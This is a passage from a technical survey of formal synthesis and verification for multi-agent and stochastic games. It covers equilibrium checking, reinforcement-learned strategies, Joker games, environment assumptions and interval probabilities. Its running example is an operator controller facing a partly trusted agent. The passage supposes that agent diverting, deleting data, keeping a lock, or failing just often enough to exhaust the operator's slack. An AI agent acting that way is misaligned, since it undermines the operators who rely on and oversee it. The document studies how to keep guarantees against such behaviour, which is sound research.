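| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |

Condurache and colleagues show that the non-cooperative version is in PSPACE for goals such as reaching a state or visiting it infinitely often, meaning it needs only polynomial memory but may still take exponential time. If the number of agents is fixed, it takes polynomial time. Their algorithm solves a game between two imaginary players. One picks the controller's actions and tries to show that any run violating φ₀ isn't an equilibrium, by naming an agent that could have deviated and achieved its goal. The other picks everyone else's actions and tries to produce a counterexample.

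All these results are for games without chance. In games with chance, an agent compares probabilities of reaching its goal, and the known bounds are worse. Koide and colleagues give a triply exponential algorithm for the non-cooperative version when all players use memoryless, possibly randomised strategies. They also show that a variant of the problem is undecidable even if strategies are deterministic with finite memory and each player only wants to reach certain final states.

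### Checking strategies over a finite horizon

Limiting the number of steps in a game with chance guarantees that an equilibrium exists, because backward induction produces one. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) therefore studies how hard it is to check whether given strategies form an equilibrium. Each agent aims to reach one of a set of states within the step limit, and each strategy is a finite-state machine that may randomise its actions.

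They find that checking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, while checking for a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete. This is surprising, because every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. The stronger condition is easier to check because it is local. The checker only has to compute the values under the given strategies and test whether any agent could gain by changing a single action in any situation. A Nash equilibrium allows bad choices in situations that never arise, so finding a local mistake doesn't rule one out. The checker has to compute each agent's best response over the whole game, working back from the last step.

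In the delegation game, a single comparison at the agent's state shows that "the operator works alone, and the agent would divert" is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Confirming that it is a Nash equilibrium requires calculating the most each player could get by changing its whole strategy.

Small systems are easier to check than these bounds suggest. The bounds are high because Rajasekaran and Vardi write the horizon in binary, so 20 digits can describe a million steps, and because combining the agents' memories multiplies the number of states. With two agents, simple strategies and a few hundred steps, an operator can check for a Nash equilibrium by solving one moderately sized MDP per agent.

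The check is exact, and in some games every equilibrium uses irrational probabilities, so no strategy written with finitely many digits can pass, however close it is to an equilibrium. The check also covers only the given strategies, so a pass doesn't rule out other equilibria in which the specification fails.

### Learning strategies when the dynamics are unknown

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) drops the assumption that the operator knows the transition probabilities. Each agent has a temporal goal to reach by the end of an episode and a required probability of reaching it. The method compiles each goal into an automaton that tracks the episode and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the goal holds. The expected reward then equals the probability of reaching the goal, so the agents can train with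 standard reinforcement learning. The method aims for an equilibrium in which one chosen agent meets its required probability, which makes this a "some equilibrium" problem.

The researchers tested eight games:

- In four pursuit games on a slippery grid, a guard faces one or two intruders. In the "classic" versions the guard protects a target cell, and in the "capture" versions it tries to catch an intruder.
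- In Coins, each player should collect a coin of its own colour before one of the other colour.
- In Stag Hunt, two players should settle on hunting together within 20 rounds.
- In Commons Harvest, four players should each collect an apple without getting zapped by another.
- In Territory, each of two players should be the first to claim a resource alone.

The table lists the agents in a fixed order, with the guard first in the pursuit games. The last column gives the total improvement that a search found when one agent at a time changed its strategy.

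| Game | Required probability | Measured probability | Certified runs out of 5 | Improvement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, 2 players | 0.1, 0.75 | 0.979, 0.020 | 5, 0 | 0.000 |
| Capture, 2 players | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.000, 1.000 | 0, 5 | 0.000 |
| Classic, 3 players | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.011, 0.975, 0.975 | 0, 5, 5 | 0.008 |
| Capture, 3 players | 0.05, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.030, 0.969, 0.969 | 0, 5, 5 | 0.002 |
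| Coins | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.507, 0.503 | 5, 5 | 0.044 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.000, 1.000 | 5, 5 | 0.000 |
| Commons Harvest | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.817, 0.608, 0.001, 0.005 | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0.206 |
| Territory | 0.25, 0.2 | 0.923, 0.054 | 5, 1 | 0.031 |

Adalat and colleagues emphasise the most successful agent in each game, whose measured probability of success is above 0.9 in six of the eight games. They chose each game's learning algorithm based on that agent's result. Coins and Stag Hunt are the only games in which all agents meet their requirements in all five runs, and in Stag Hunt both players have the same goal. An operator in the position of the two-player intruder in the classic game would succeed 2% of the time.

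The certificates are statistical. After training, Adalat and colleagues fixed the strategies and ran 1,000 new episodes for each of five training runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured frequency is within

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 1000)) ≈ 0.043

of the true probability with 95% confidence. A run counts as certified if the requirement is still met after subtracting this margin, which is slightly larger when it has to cover several agents at once. The certificate needs no knowledge of the dynamics, but it applies only while every agent follows its learned strategy.

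There is no such certificate for stability. To look for profitable deviations, Adalat and colleagues froze all agents but one and trained that agent further for a limited time. The comparison is noisy. With 32 episodes per comparison, the error margin for two agents is about 0.52, ten times the 0.05 they want to detect. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 3,500 episodes, and the search could still miss a better strategy. They say that low scores don't establish stability.

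The search found no improvement on the learned strategies in the two-player capture game, but it seems to have missed one for the guard. Adalat and colleagues computed numerically that the guard can guarantee a capture probability of about 0.130, whatever the intruder does. They use this value to show that no equilibrium, even with a tolerance of 0.05, gives the guard more than 0.18, so more training can't get it to the required 0.3. But the value also implies that the learned strategies aren't an equilibrium. The learned guard catches practically nobody, so it could gain at least 0.08 by switching to the strategy that guarantees 0.130, even after allowing for sampling error. The intruder's certificate, which puts its success probability above 0.95, is correct against the learned guard, but against a guard using that strategy the probability would be at most 0.87.

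Nash-Q, one of the learning algorithms, is proven to converge to an equilibrium under certain conditions. It finished only Stag Hunt and ran out of time after 96 hours on each of the other games.

### When the goal formula is wrong

All these methods take the other agent's goal as given. With one other agent and no randomness, an operator can test how much a controller depends on that goal. If the agent can achieve its goal φ₁ against the controller, its rational strategies are exactly those that achieve it. The controller then guarantees its own goal φ₀ in every equilibrium if every run that satisfies φ₁ also satisfies φ₀. If the agent can't achieve φ₁, all its strategies are equally rational, so the controller has to guarantee φ₀ against any behaviour.

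The table applies this test to tit for tat, with different true goals for node 1.

| True goal of node 1 | Can it reach the goal? | Does φ₀ hold in every equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Download infinitely often | yes | yes |
| Download at least once every ten steps | yes | yes |
| Download once | yes | no |
| Download infinitely often, but eventually stop uploading | no | no |

An error in the second row does no harm, because the true goal is more demanding than the assumed one and node 1 can still reach it. In the third row, node 1 downloads in the first step and has no further reason to upload. In the fourth, tit for tat makes node 1's goal impossible, so it loses nothing by never uploading. No other controller would help in either case.

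The cooperative version accepts tit for tat in all four rows, because each has an equilibrium in which node 1 uploads forever. The operator would therefore get no warning of the problem. The non-cooperative version detects it, but only if the operator tests the right formula, so it makes sense to test several plausible goals.

In the previous section, an operator could compare the uncertainty in a payoff with the agent's margin. Yes-or-no goals without chance have no such margin, and "download once" differs from "download infinitely often" by a single G. The second formula, φ₀′, still holds in all four rows. If the operator is wrong about node 1's goal, node 0 may never download anything, but it uploads at most once more than node 1 does.

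## Counting the help that is needed, and keeping a floor without it

An operator may know that an agent sometimes helps but not know its payoffs or goals. Equilibrium methods can't be used without that information, and worst-case synthesis ignores the help. The operator can still ask how much help a task needs, and at which points. *With a Little Help from Your Friends* (van den Bos and Stoelinga, 2023) addresses this question by letting the controller choose the agent's move as well as its own, and penalizing it for doing so.

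### The price of a Joker

In a Joker game, the controller and the agent move at the same time, and each pair of actions leads to one of a set of possible next states, with no probabilities assigned to them. If the controller plays an ordinary action a, it has to cope with any action x by the agent and any next state that can follow. It can instead play a Joker (a, x, s′), which fixes its own action, the agent's action and the next state. Each Joker adds 1 to the controller's total, and each ordinary action adds 0.

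- The cost of a run is the number of Jokers before it reaches the target, or ∞ if it never gets there.
- The cost of a controller is the cost of the most expensive run that can occur under it.
- The cost of a state is the cost of the cheapest controller that starts there.

The algorithm works backwards from the target:

1. Start with the target. Keep adding states in which the controller has an action that leads into the set whatever the agent does. All these states cost 0.
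2. Add every state from which at least one pair of actions can lead into the set. These states need one more Joker.
3. Extend the set as in step 1. The new states cost the same as those from step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new appears. The target is out of reach from any state still missing, even with full cooperation.

Suppose an operator wants to publish a report, but needs some data and a file that the agent has locked.

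| State | What can happen there | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A: start | operator asks the agent for the data (to B) or collects it alone (to C) | 1 |
| B: asked | agent sends the data (to D) or deletes it (dead end) | 2 |
| C: collecting | operator finishes (to D) | 1 |
| D: file locked | agent releases the lock (to E) or keeps it (stays in D) | 1 |
| E: file free | operator publishes | 0 |

Step 1 adds E. Step 2 adds D, because the agent could release the lock. Step 3 adds C, which always leads to D, and then A, where the operator can choose C. B can't be added until the second round, because the agent could delete the data. The controller that needs the fewest Jokers therefore collects the data alone and uses its one Joker on the lock.

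### What the count means in practice

Nobody can play a Joker against a real agent, so the count is the number of cooperative moves the operator has to secure by some other means, such as an administrator's right to break the lock, a contract or a payment. Once the operator has secured the release of the lock, the report appears whatever the agent does elsewhere. The operator needs that particular move, because an agent that sends the data and then keeps the lock has also cooperated once, but the report stays unpublished.

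If the operator can't secure the agent's move, the controller can still play its own half of each Joker, with no guarantee that the agent will play the other half. Van den Bos and Stoelinga call this a Joker-inspired strategy. It resembles a best-effort strategy, which *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes as enforcing the goal as soon as the agent's cooperation makes that possible. But best effort permits both routes to the locked file, because there could be an agent that releases the lock only if the operator asked it for the data first, whereas counting Jokers favors the route through C.

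The count treats all favours alike, although a refusal at D only delays the project and a refusal at B ends it. It also leaves out how likely the agent is to grant each favour. A plan that needs two independent favours, each granted with probability 0.9, is more likely to succeed than a plan that needs one favour granted with probability 0.5.

A Joker also overrides chance, which makes the count hard to interpret in a model where luck matters. In the delegation game, working alone and delegating each require one Joker, although the probability of success is 0.7 alone and 0.95 with help. Working alone requires one because the attempt may fail. When delegating, a single Joker covers both the agent's help and the luck still needed for the task to succeed.

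Randomising can reduce the number of Jokers needed. If the audit game with two logs repeats every night, an operator with a fixed schedule needs one Joker to catch the agent. An operator who flips a coin every night needs none, because they eventually catch the agent with probability 1.

### Joker-inspired tests of four systems

Software testers face a similar problem, since a program isn't adversarial but doesn't reliably respond the way a test needs. Van den Bos and Stoelinga had a tester try to steer four simulated systems into chosen states: a TCP connection (26 states), a leader-election algorithm (105), a drinks vending machine (269) and Dropbox's file storage (752). They picked 5 targets for TCP and 15 for each of the others. For each target, they compared 10,000 runs of a Joker-inspired test with 10,000 runs of a tester choosing at random.

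The Joker-inspired tests reached every target more often than random testing, and their successful runs took fewer moves on average in all four systems. Random testing never reached five of the vending machine's targets, while the Joker-inspired tests reached each of them more than 3,500 times.

The simulated systems chose their actions uniformly at random, so every favour the tester needed had a fair chance of occurring. The results show that planning to need few favours helps when the other side is indifferent, but not how the strategy performs against an agent that withholds a crucial favour.

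### Writing the help into the specification

An operator who expects the favours but can't secure them may write them down as an assumption. The specification then becomes

assumption → guarantee,

and the controller has to satisfy this implication against every behaviour. Software can help to find the assumption. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, start from a specification that no controller can guarantee and compute an assumption that makes it achievable. Their algorithm first forbids as few of the environment's moves as possible. It then adds fairness conditions, for example that an agent which keeps getting the chance to release a lock eventually does so.

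The implication has a known defect, because a controller can satisfy it by making the assumption false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured, and then injures one. Their formal example is

(G F r ∧ G (r → X (¬r W g))) → G (r → X g).

Here r is a request, g is a grant, and ¬r W g means that no new request comes before a grant, so if no grant ever comes, neither does a new request. The assumption is that requests keep coming, but never a second one before the first is granted. The guarantee is that every request gets a grant in the next step. A controller that never grants anything satisfies the formula, because after the first request the environment must either make another before a grant or stop making requests, and both break the assumption.

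An operator could run into the same problem with the locked file. A controller that can suspend the agent can satisfy "if the agent eventually releases the lock, the report appears" by suspending the agent and publishing nothing.

One remedy is to check that the agent can make the assumption true whatever the controller does. The check is an ordinary synthesis problem with the roles swapped. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) builds this condition into its definition of an assumption. Both examples fail the check. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, because it also rules out assumptions that a well-behaved controller would never undermine.

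GR(1) synthesis partly closes the loophole in the formula above by requiring the controller to keep its step-by-step guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its step-by-step assumptions. But if the guarantee is only that a grant comes *eventually*, the controller can still withhold every grant.

A second weakness matters more with a partly trusted agent. If the agent breaks the assumption even once, the implication is true whatever the controller does, so the operator can lose the whole guarantee. In another of Bloem and colleagues' examples, a system has to grant two kinds of request but never both at once, on the assumption that the two kinds never arrive together. If they arrive together even once, the system may ignore every later request.

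### A deadline and a good average

Synthesis beyond the worst case avoids this by making the most important requirement unconditional. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, start from a game and a stochastic model of the other player. Let f be a number that measures how good a run is. They look for a single finite-memory controller such that

- f > μ on every run that any strategy of the other player can produce;
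- the expected value of f is above ν if the other player follows the stochastic model.

The first threshold is the floor. If f measures a cost, such as time, both inequalities point the other way.

*Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (Randour, 2016) illustrates the idea with an employee who has to get to work within 60 minutes and would like a short journey on average. Driving takes 21, 31 or 71 minutes, with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. The train is on time with probability 0.9, and then takes 37 minutes. Each delay adds three minutes and is followed by another with probability 0.1.

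| Plan | Average (minutes) | Worst case (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 33 | 71 |
| Bicycle | 45 | 45 |
| Train, waiting as long as it takes | 37.3 | no limit |
| Train, but home and bicycle after three delays | 37.3 | 58 |

The car has the best average but can miss the deadline. The last plan always meets the deadline, and its average is close to the train's because three delays in a row are rare. One more wait would raise the worst case to 61 minutes. The controller needs memory to count the delays, while the best controller for only the average or only the worst case needs no memory.

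The train could also stand for an AI agent, and the bicycle for the operator's own slower program. The controller lets the agent try as long as there is still enough time for the slower program to finish the job.

One way to compute such a plan is to include the elapsed time in the state, delete every choice after which the controller can no longer guarantee the deadline, and minimise the average using only the remaining choices. The number of states then grows with the deadline's value, not just with its number of digits. Bruyère and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows in the same way, and prove that the problem is NP-hard.

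For long-run averages, their method also removes the states from which the controller can't guarantee the floor. It then looks for end components of the remaining model in which the controller can guarantee the floor without leaving, and maximises the expected value the controller can collect there. Deciding whether a controller exists is in NP and coNP, as it is for the worst case alone, but the controller may need a lot of memory.

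A floor on every run is too strict for the delegation game, where even working alone fails 30% of the time. The operator can set a floor on the probability of success instead. Suppose they delegate with probability d and believe that the agent helps with probability 0.9. Success then has probability

0.7 + 0.175d if the belief is right, and at least 0.7 − 0.5d whatever the agent does.

An operator who requires a floor of 0.5 can choose d = 0.4 and get an expected success of 0.77. Each percentage point gained in expected success lowers the floor by almost three points, so accepting a lower floor is worthwhile only for an operator who is fairly confident in the agent. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) studies a related compromise, in which a run's payoff has to exceed the floor only with a given probability.

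### One requirement on every run, another with probability 1

The same idea applies to temporal specifications. A controller satisfies a formula *surely* if every possible run satisfies it, and *almost surely* if the runs that violate it have total probability 0. A sender who repeats a message until it gets through an unreliable network succeeds almost surely but not surely, because all the attempts could fail.

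*Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (Doyen and Guha, 2026) combines a sure requirement with an almost-sure one. Its games include chance and an opponent who works against both requirements. A modeller can represent a partly trusted agent by treating its choices as chance. The sure requirement must then hold whatever the agent does, and only the almost-sure requirement relies on the agent behaving randomly.

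One of the paper's examples, which comes from earlier work, is easy to restate with an agent. A controller has a recurring job to get done. At each request, it can ask the agent, which does the job with some probability h, or call a human, who always does it. The sure requirement is that the job gets done infinitely often, and the almost-sure requirement is that the controller calls the human only finitely often.

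A fixed limit on the number of requests doesn't work. If the controller calls the human after ten refusals in a row, this happens with the same positive probability every time the job comes up, and therefore infinitely often. The controller has to become more patient. The first time the job comes up it asks once before calling the human, the second time up to twice, and so on. The expected number of calls is

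(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + … = (1 − h)/h,

which is finite for any h above 0.

| Chance h that the agent helps | Expected calls to the human | Does the job get done infinitely often? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| 0.01 | 99 | yes |
| 0 | no limit | yes |

The controller doesn't need to know h. Doyen and Guha's results also don't depend on the exact probabilities, as long as the ones they model as positive really are positive. If the agent never helps, the almost-sure requirement fails but the sure requirement still holds.

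As with the philosophers, "infinitely often" sets no deadline. If the agent stops helping after 1,000 jobs, the controller makes 1,001 useless requests before it calls the human. An operator with deadlines would do better to cap the number of requests and accept an occasional call to the human.

In general, Doyen and Guha's controller follows a strategy that satisfies both requirements with probability 1. If it goes a long time without progress on the sure requirement, it switches to a strategy that forces progress, even at the expense of the other requirement, and then switches back. It waits longer each time before switching, so with probability 1 it switches only finitely often.

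To find out where such a controller exists, their algorithm takes both requirements as parity conditions: for each, the highest number that recurs forever must be even. Let d be the highest number for the sure condition. If d is even, the algorithm

1. keeps only the states from which the controller can satisfy both conditions with probability 1;
2. sets aside the states from which the controller can force a visit to d on every run;
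3. solves the rest of the game by calling itself, counting any run that leaves the rest as won;
4. stops if the controller wins everywhere in the rest. Otherwise, it discards the losing states, together with those from which the opponent can reach them with positive probability, and solves what remains.

If d is odd, the algorithm first sets aside the states from which the opponent can reach d with positive probability. It solves the rest, adds the states from which the controller can force the game into a winning state, and continues with what is left.

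The problem is coNP-complete, and the algorithm can take exponential time. The previous method went through all the opponent's memoryless strategies, which always takes exponential time, and it didn't produce a controller. If one of the two conditions uses a fixed number of priorities, the problem is in both NP and coNP, and if both do, it takes polynomial time. The example with the human is in the polynomial-time class, although its controller needs a counter that grows forever. The controller needs only finite memory if the almost-sure requirement has the form G F p, and no memory if the sure requirement has the form F G p.

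An operator might want the second requirement to hold with probability 0.9 instead of 1. Researchers have solved this problem for MDPs, which covers a single agent whose choices the modeller treats as chance. Doyen and Guha list it as open for games with an opponent. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the combination to MDPs with requirements on averages over short stretches of a run.

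### If the agent departs from the model

These methods suit a partly trusted agent because the proof of the floor doesn't use the stochastic model. The success probability of Huang and Cao's controller for the dining philosophers fell from 1 to 0 when philosopher 3 took an action that its assumed policy gave probability zero. Bruyère and colleagues explicitly allow their stochastic model to give probability zero to actions that only a hostile player would take, and the floor still covers those actions.

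The average has no such protection. If the trains stop running, the employee who always tries the train first arrives after 58 minutes every day, 13 minutes later than by bicycle. An agent that knows the controller can deliberately impose the same kind of loss on an operator by failing just often enough to use up all the slack. The operator should therefore set the floor at a level they could accept permanently.

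The controller must also be able to guarantee the floor without help. Bruyère and colleagues' algorithm for long-run averages returns "no" at once if the controller can't do this from the initial state. With the dining philosophers, "philosophers 1 and 2 both eat infinitely often" can't be the floor, because philosopher 3 can keep a fork forever. The operator has to choose something weaker. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice for goals on finite runs. Given a list of objectives, the method selects a largest set that the controller can guarantee in advance. A further version adds stronger guarantees during the run if the other side's behaviour makes them possible.

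A controller can also correct its model of the agent while running. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute a template that describes a family of controllers, all of which satisfy the specification with probability 1 against any opponent. In some states, the template only requires that a robot move in each of two directions with positive probability. The robot can observe which way another robot tends to go and adjust its own probabilities to reach its goal sooner, while staying within the family. The experiment used an opponent with fixed action probabilities. If the agent changed its habits, the robot's estimates would be out of date and it would take longer to reach its goal, but it would still satisfy the specification with probability 1.

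## Probabilities known only within intervals

Most of the proofs so far assume that the chance probabilities in the model are exact, but people have to estimate them from data or set them by judgement. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, instead allow a range for each probability, such as 0.65 to 0.75, and compute what a controller can guarantee for every value in the range. They extended PRISM-games to solve two-player versions of these games, with either worst-case or equilibrium play.

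### Nature chooses the probabilities

An interval game has the same players, states and actions as a concurrent stochastic game, but it has a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability for each state, joint action and successor state. After a joint action, any distribution over successor states that respects the bounds is possible. Choosing one such distribution for every state and joint action gives a transition function δ, so an interval game represents a set of ordinary stochastic games, one for each δ.

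He and Parker add an imaginary player, "nature", who picks δ to do the most damage. Write P(σ, τ, δ) for the probability that the specification holds when the operator follows σ, the agent follows τ and the transition function is δ. The robust value is

max over σ of min over τ and δ of P(σ, τ, δ).

Suppose the operator in the delegation game knows only that the chance of success is 0.65 to 0.75 if the operator works alone, 0.92 to 0.97 if the agent helps, and 0.1 to 0.3 if the agent diverts. The robust value is max(0.65, min(0.92, 0.1)) = 0.65, compared with 0.7 in the exact game.

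The intervals describe how the environment responds after both sides act. The agent's payoffs and available actions are still exact, and the agent chooses freely among those actions. The range from 0.92 to 0.97 reflects uncertainty about how much the agent's help achieves, not about whether the agent will help.

Nature picks the probabilities separately for each state and joint action. This is pessimistic if a single unknown cause affects many states. For example, if a robot's operator doesn't know how slippery the floor is, the set of possible games includes ones in which the floor is slippery exactly where slipping would do the most harm.

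The robust value is the same whether nature picks the probabilities before or after the players pick their strategies, as He and Parker prove. Learning the true probabilities before choosing a controller would help the operator in many of the games in the set, but not in the worst one.

One way to compute this value is to turn the interval game into an ordinary one. After each joint action, the game enters an extra state where nature picks the distribution. The expected value is linear in the probabilities, so nature only needs to choose among the corners of the set of allowed distributions, and there are finitely many of these. In worst-case synthesis, nature and the opponent share the objective of making the controller fail, so He and Parker merge them into one player, which leaves an ordinary two-player game.

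The tool doesn't have to build the extra states, because a simple procedure finds nature's best choice. It gives every successor its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the successors with the lowest values first, up to each one's upper bound. In the earlier example of an operator trying to repair a machine, the operator might have only probability ranges for the outcomes of the first attempt.

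| Outcome | Value | Range | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ruined | 0 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Job passes to the agent | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Machine repaired | 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.75. Of the remaining 0.25, 0.10 goes to "ruined" and 0.15 to "passes to the agent". The robust value is 0.45 · 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.535, compared with 0.62 for the exact probabilities. The tool repeats this for every joint action in every round of value iteration and then solves the resulting matrix game.

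He and Parker warn that their stopping rule doesn't bound the error, the same weakness as in earlier versions of the tool. *Stopping criteria for value iteration on concurrent stochastic reachability and safety games* gives a version of value iteration with guaranteed precision for ordinary concurrent games. That version should therefore also work on the games this reduction produces.

### Equilibria that hold for every probability

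A robust Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every game in the set. As in the exact case, the pair must be an equilibrium from every state, and He and Parker allow a small tolerance ε for objectives without a deadline.

This strong condition is justified because the agent may know or find out which game in the set is the real one, even though the operator doesn't know. In a robust equilibrium, the agent has no reason to change its strategy even if it knows the real game.

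A robust equilibrium may not exist, even if every game in the set has an equilibrium. In He and Parker's example, only player 2's choice between two actions, b₁ and b₂, matters. Player 2 reaches its target with probability p after b₁ and q after b₂, where p and q can each be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Each individual game has an equilibrium in which player 2 picks the action with the higher probability.

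Suppose player 2 picks b₁ with probability α, so that it succeeds with probability αp + (1 − α)q.

- If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, it could gain 0.8(1 − α) by always picking b₁.
- If p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, it could gain 0.8α by always picking b₂.

No α makes both gains zero, so there is no robust equilibrium. Even the best compromise, α = 1/2, leaves a possible gain of 0.4, so a small tolerance doesn't help.

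The overlap between the ranges causes the trouble. If p were between 0.6 and 0.9 and q between 0.1 and 0.5, always picking b₁ would be a robust equilibrium. In the delegation game with the ranges above, and an agent that gets 1 for helping and 0.6 for diverting, "delegate and help" is also a robust equilibrium. Delegating gives the operator at least 0.92, while working alone gives at most 0.75.

An operator can also represent uncertainty about a payoff by replacing it with a chance of winning a prize, where the probability is known only within an interval. Suppose the prize is worth 1.25 to the agent. Helping wins it with probability 0.8, for an expected value of 1, and diverting wins it with a probability between 0.72 and 0.88, for an expected value between 0.9 and 1.1. Neither action is best across the whole interval, so the game has no exact robust equilibrium. If the operator instead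 used a single estimate of 0.99 for the value of diverting, helping would look better and the operator would miss this problem.

For equilibria, nature becomes a third player who minimises the sum of the other two players' payoffs. Every robust equilibrium is an equilibrium of this three-player game, but some equilibria of the three-player game are not robust. He and Parker give a single-round example in which the probability p lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

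| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks A** | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| **Player 1 picks B** | 0.2, 0.7 | 2p, 1 − p |

If both players pick B, the sum is 1 + p, so nature picks p = 0.2. The payoffs are then 0.4 and 0.8, and neither player gains by switching to A. But at p = 0.4, player 2 gets only 0.6 and would gain 0.1 by switching. For each candidate, the tool therefore computes the most either player could gain by deviating under any allowed probabilities, and discards the candidate if this exceeds the tolerance. In this example, it discards (B, B) and keeps (A, A).

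The value computed for each player is that player's payoff when nature minimises the *sum*, so it may be higher than the player's own worst case. If player 2 got only 0.5 by switching to A, (B, B) would be a robust equilibrium with a value of 0.8 for player 2, although player 2 could end up with 0.6. An operator who wants a guarantee for their own objective can get one by fixing both strategies and minimising that objective separately.

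### Running times and lost value

For the benchmarks, He and Parker took existing PRISM-games models and turned every probability other than 0 and 1 into an interval extending 0.01 in each direction, or about 0.004 for ALOHA. Worst-case synthesis took at most about twice as long as with exact probabilities, on models with up to 2.2 million states. The largest ALOHA model took 71 minutes instead of 78, because value iteration converged in fewer rounds.

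Computing equilibria takes far longer. For two robots on a 12 × 12 grid, the running time rose from 9 seconds to 48 minutes. For an ALOHA model with 413,035 states, the largest that finished within two hours, it rose from 4 seconds to 55 minutes. The tool has to list and filter the equilibria in each state, and the listing alone can take exponential time.

The next table shows how much of the worst-case value is lost. In the first three rows, a robot must reach its goal before a deadline without crashing into another robot. In the last two, a radio user must get messages through in at least half of the time slots despite a jammer.

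| Model | Exact probabilities | Widened by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, 4 × 4 grid, 4 steps | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Robots, 8 × 8 grid, 8 steps | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Robots, 12 × 12 grid, 12 steps | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Jamming, 6 slots | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Jamming, 12 slots | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The loss is much larger than 0.01 because it builds up over the run. A twelve-step plan succeeds with probability 0.54 if each step succeeds with probability 0.95, but with probability 0.48 if each step succeeds with probability 0.94. He and Parker find that wider intervals lower the value further, especially in large models with many connections between states. They also solve one model with nature on the controller's side, which gives an upper bound and shows how much the uncertainty matters.

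The reported expected times don't look like guarantees. On the 12 × 12 grid, the robot's minimum expected time falls from 13.15 to 12.84 steps when the intervals widen. The wider set still includes the exact game, so the worst-case time can't be below 13.15. Nature seems to have minimised the time in these runs, which helps the robot. An operator who needs an upper bound on a quantity such as time should check that nature is set to maximise it.

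In the benchmarks, too, the tool finds no robust equilibrium when two robots each minimise their expected time to reach their goals, so the operator gets neither a value nor a controller.

### Treating the agent's policy as uncertain chance

An operator who knows roughly how often the agent helps can use intervals for that too. The modeller treats the agent's choice as chance, as Huang and Cao do with philosopher 3, but gives each action a range instead of an exact probability. Only the operator is left as a player, so the result is an interval MDP, the one-player version of an interval game. Let b stand for the agent's action and π for a distribution over its actions within the ranges. The highest probability of success that the operator can guarantee from state s is then

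x(s) = max over a of min over π of Σ π(b) · δ(s, a, b)(s′) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over the agent's actions b and the successors s′. The modeller could also merge the two steps and work out one range for each successor state. That is valid but can lower the guarantee, because nature can then combine probabilities that no single π produces.

In the delegation game, suppose the agent helps with a probability p between 0.75 and 0.95, and the other probabilities are exact again. Delegating succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.75p, which is lowest at p = 0.75:

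0.2 + 0.75 · 0.75 = 0.7625.

This beats working alone, so the operator delegates. But if the specification requires a success probability of 0.8, the proof fails. The requirement may well hold, since the true probability could be as high as 0.9125, but to prove it the operator would have to raise the lower bound on p to 0.8, and lowering the upper bound wouldn't help.

| Range for p | Guarantee when delegating | Operator's choice | Guaranteed success |
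|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.9 | 0.875 | Delegate | 0.875 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.8375 | Delegate | 0.8375 |
| 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.7625 | Delegate | 0.7625 |
| 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.65 | Work alone | 0.7 |

The intervals also cover an agent that adapts to the controller, which a fixed policy excludes, as long as p stays within its range. Nature can choose a different p each time, based on everything that has happened so far. If the controller delegates on each of three attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is at least 1 − 0.2375³, or about 0.987.

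But the range has to hold at every attempt, given everything that happened before it. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the agent is a reliable helper and a 25% chance that it always diverts. Before the first attempt, the probability of help is 0.75 for each of the three attempts, which seems to fit the range. After one failure, the agent is probably the kind that diverts, and the probability of help on the next attempt drops to about 0.16. Overall, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is only 0.872. An operator who doesn't know the agent's motives has to take this case seriously, and an average rate of help doesn't rule it out.

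### Actions with probability zero

He and Parker allow a transition's lower bound to be 0 only if its upper bound is also 0. Each transition therefore either is impossible in every game in the set or has at least some fixed positive probability in all of them, so all the transition functions share one support. This requirement limits the intervals in the robot benchmark to less than 0.05 in each direction, presumably because the rarest transition has probability 0.05.

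Requiring a shared support keeps the computation manageable, because the tool can work out once, for the whole set of allowed probabilities, which states can reach the target. Without this requirement, values can jump, as in Chatterjee's two-state example. The tool by He and Parker handles only goals of reaching a target or collecting rewards, and they leave more general temporal specifications to future work. A shared support also helps with LTL, because the end components of an interval MDP depend only on the support and so are the same for all allowed probabilities. The operator can build the product with the automaton as usual and compute the robust probability of reaching an accepting end component.

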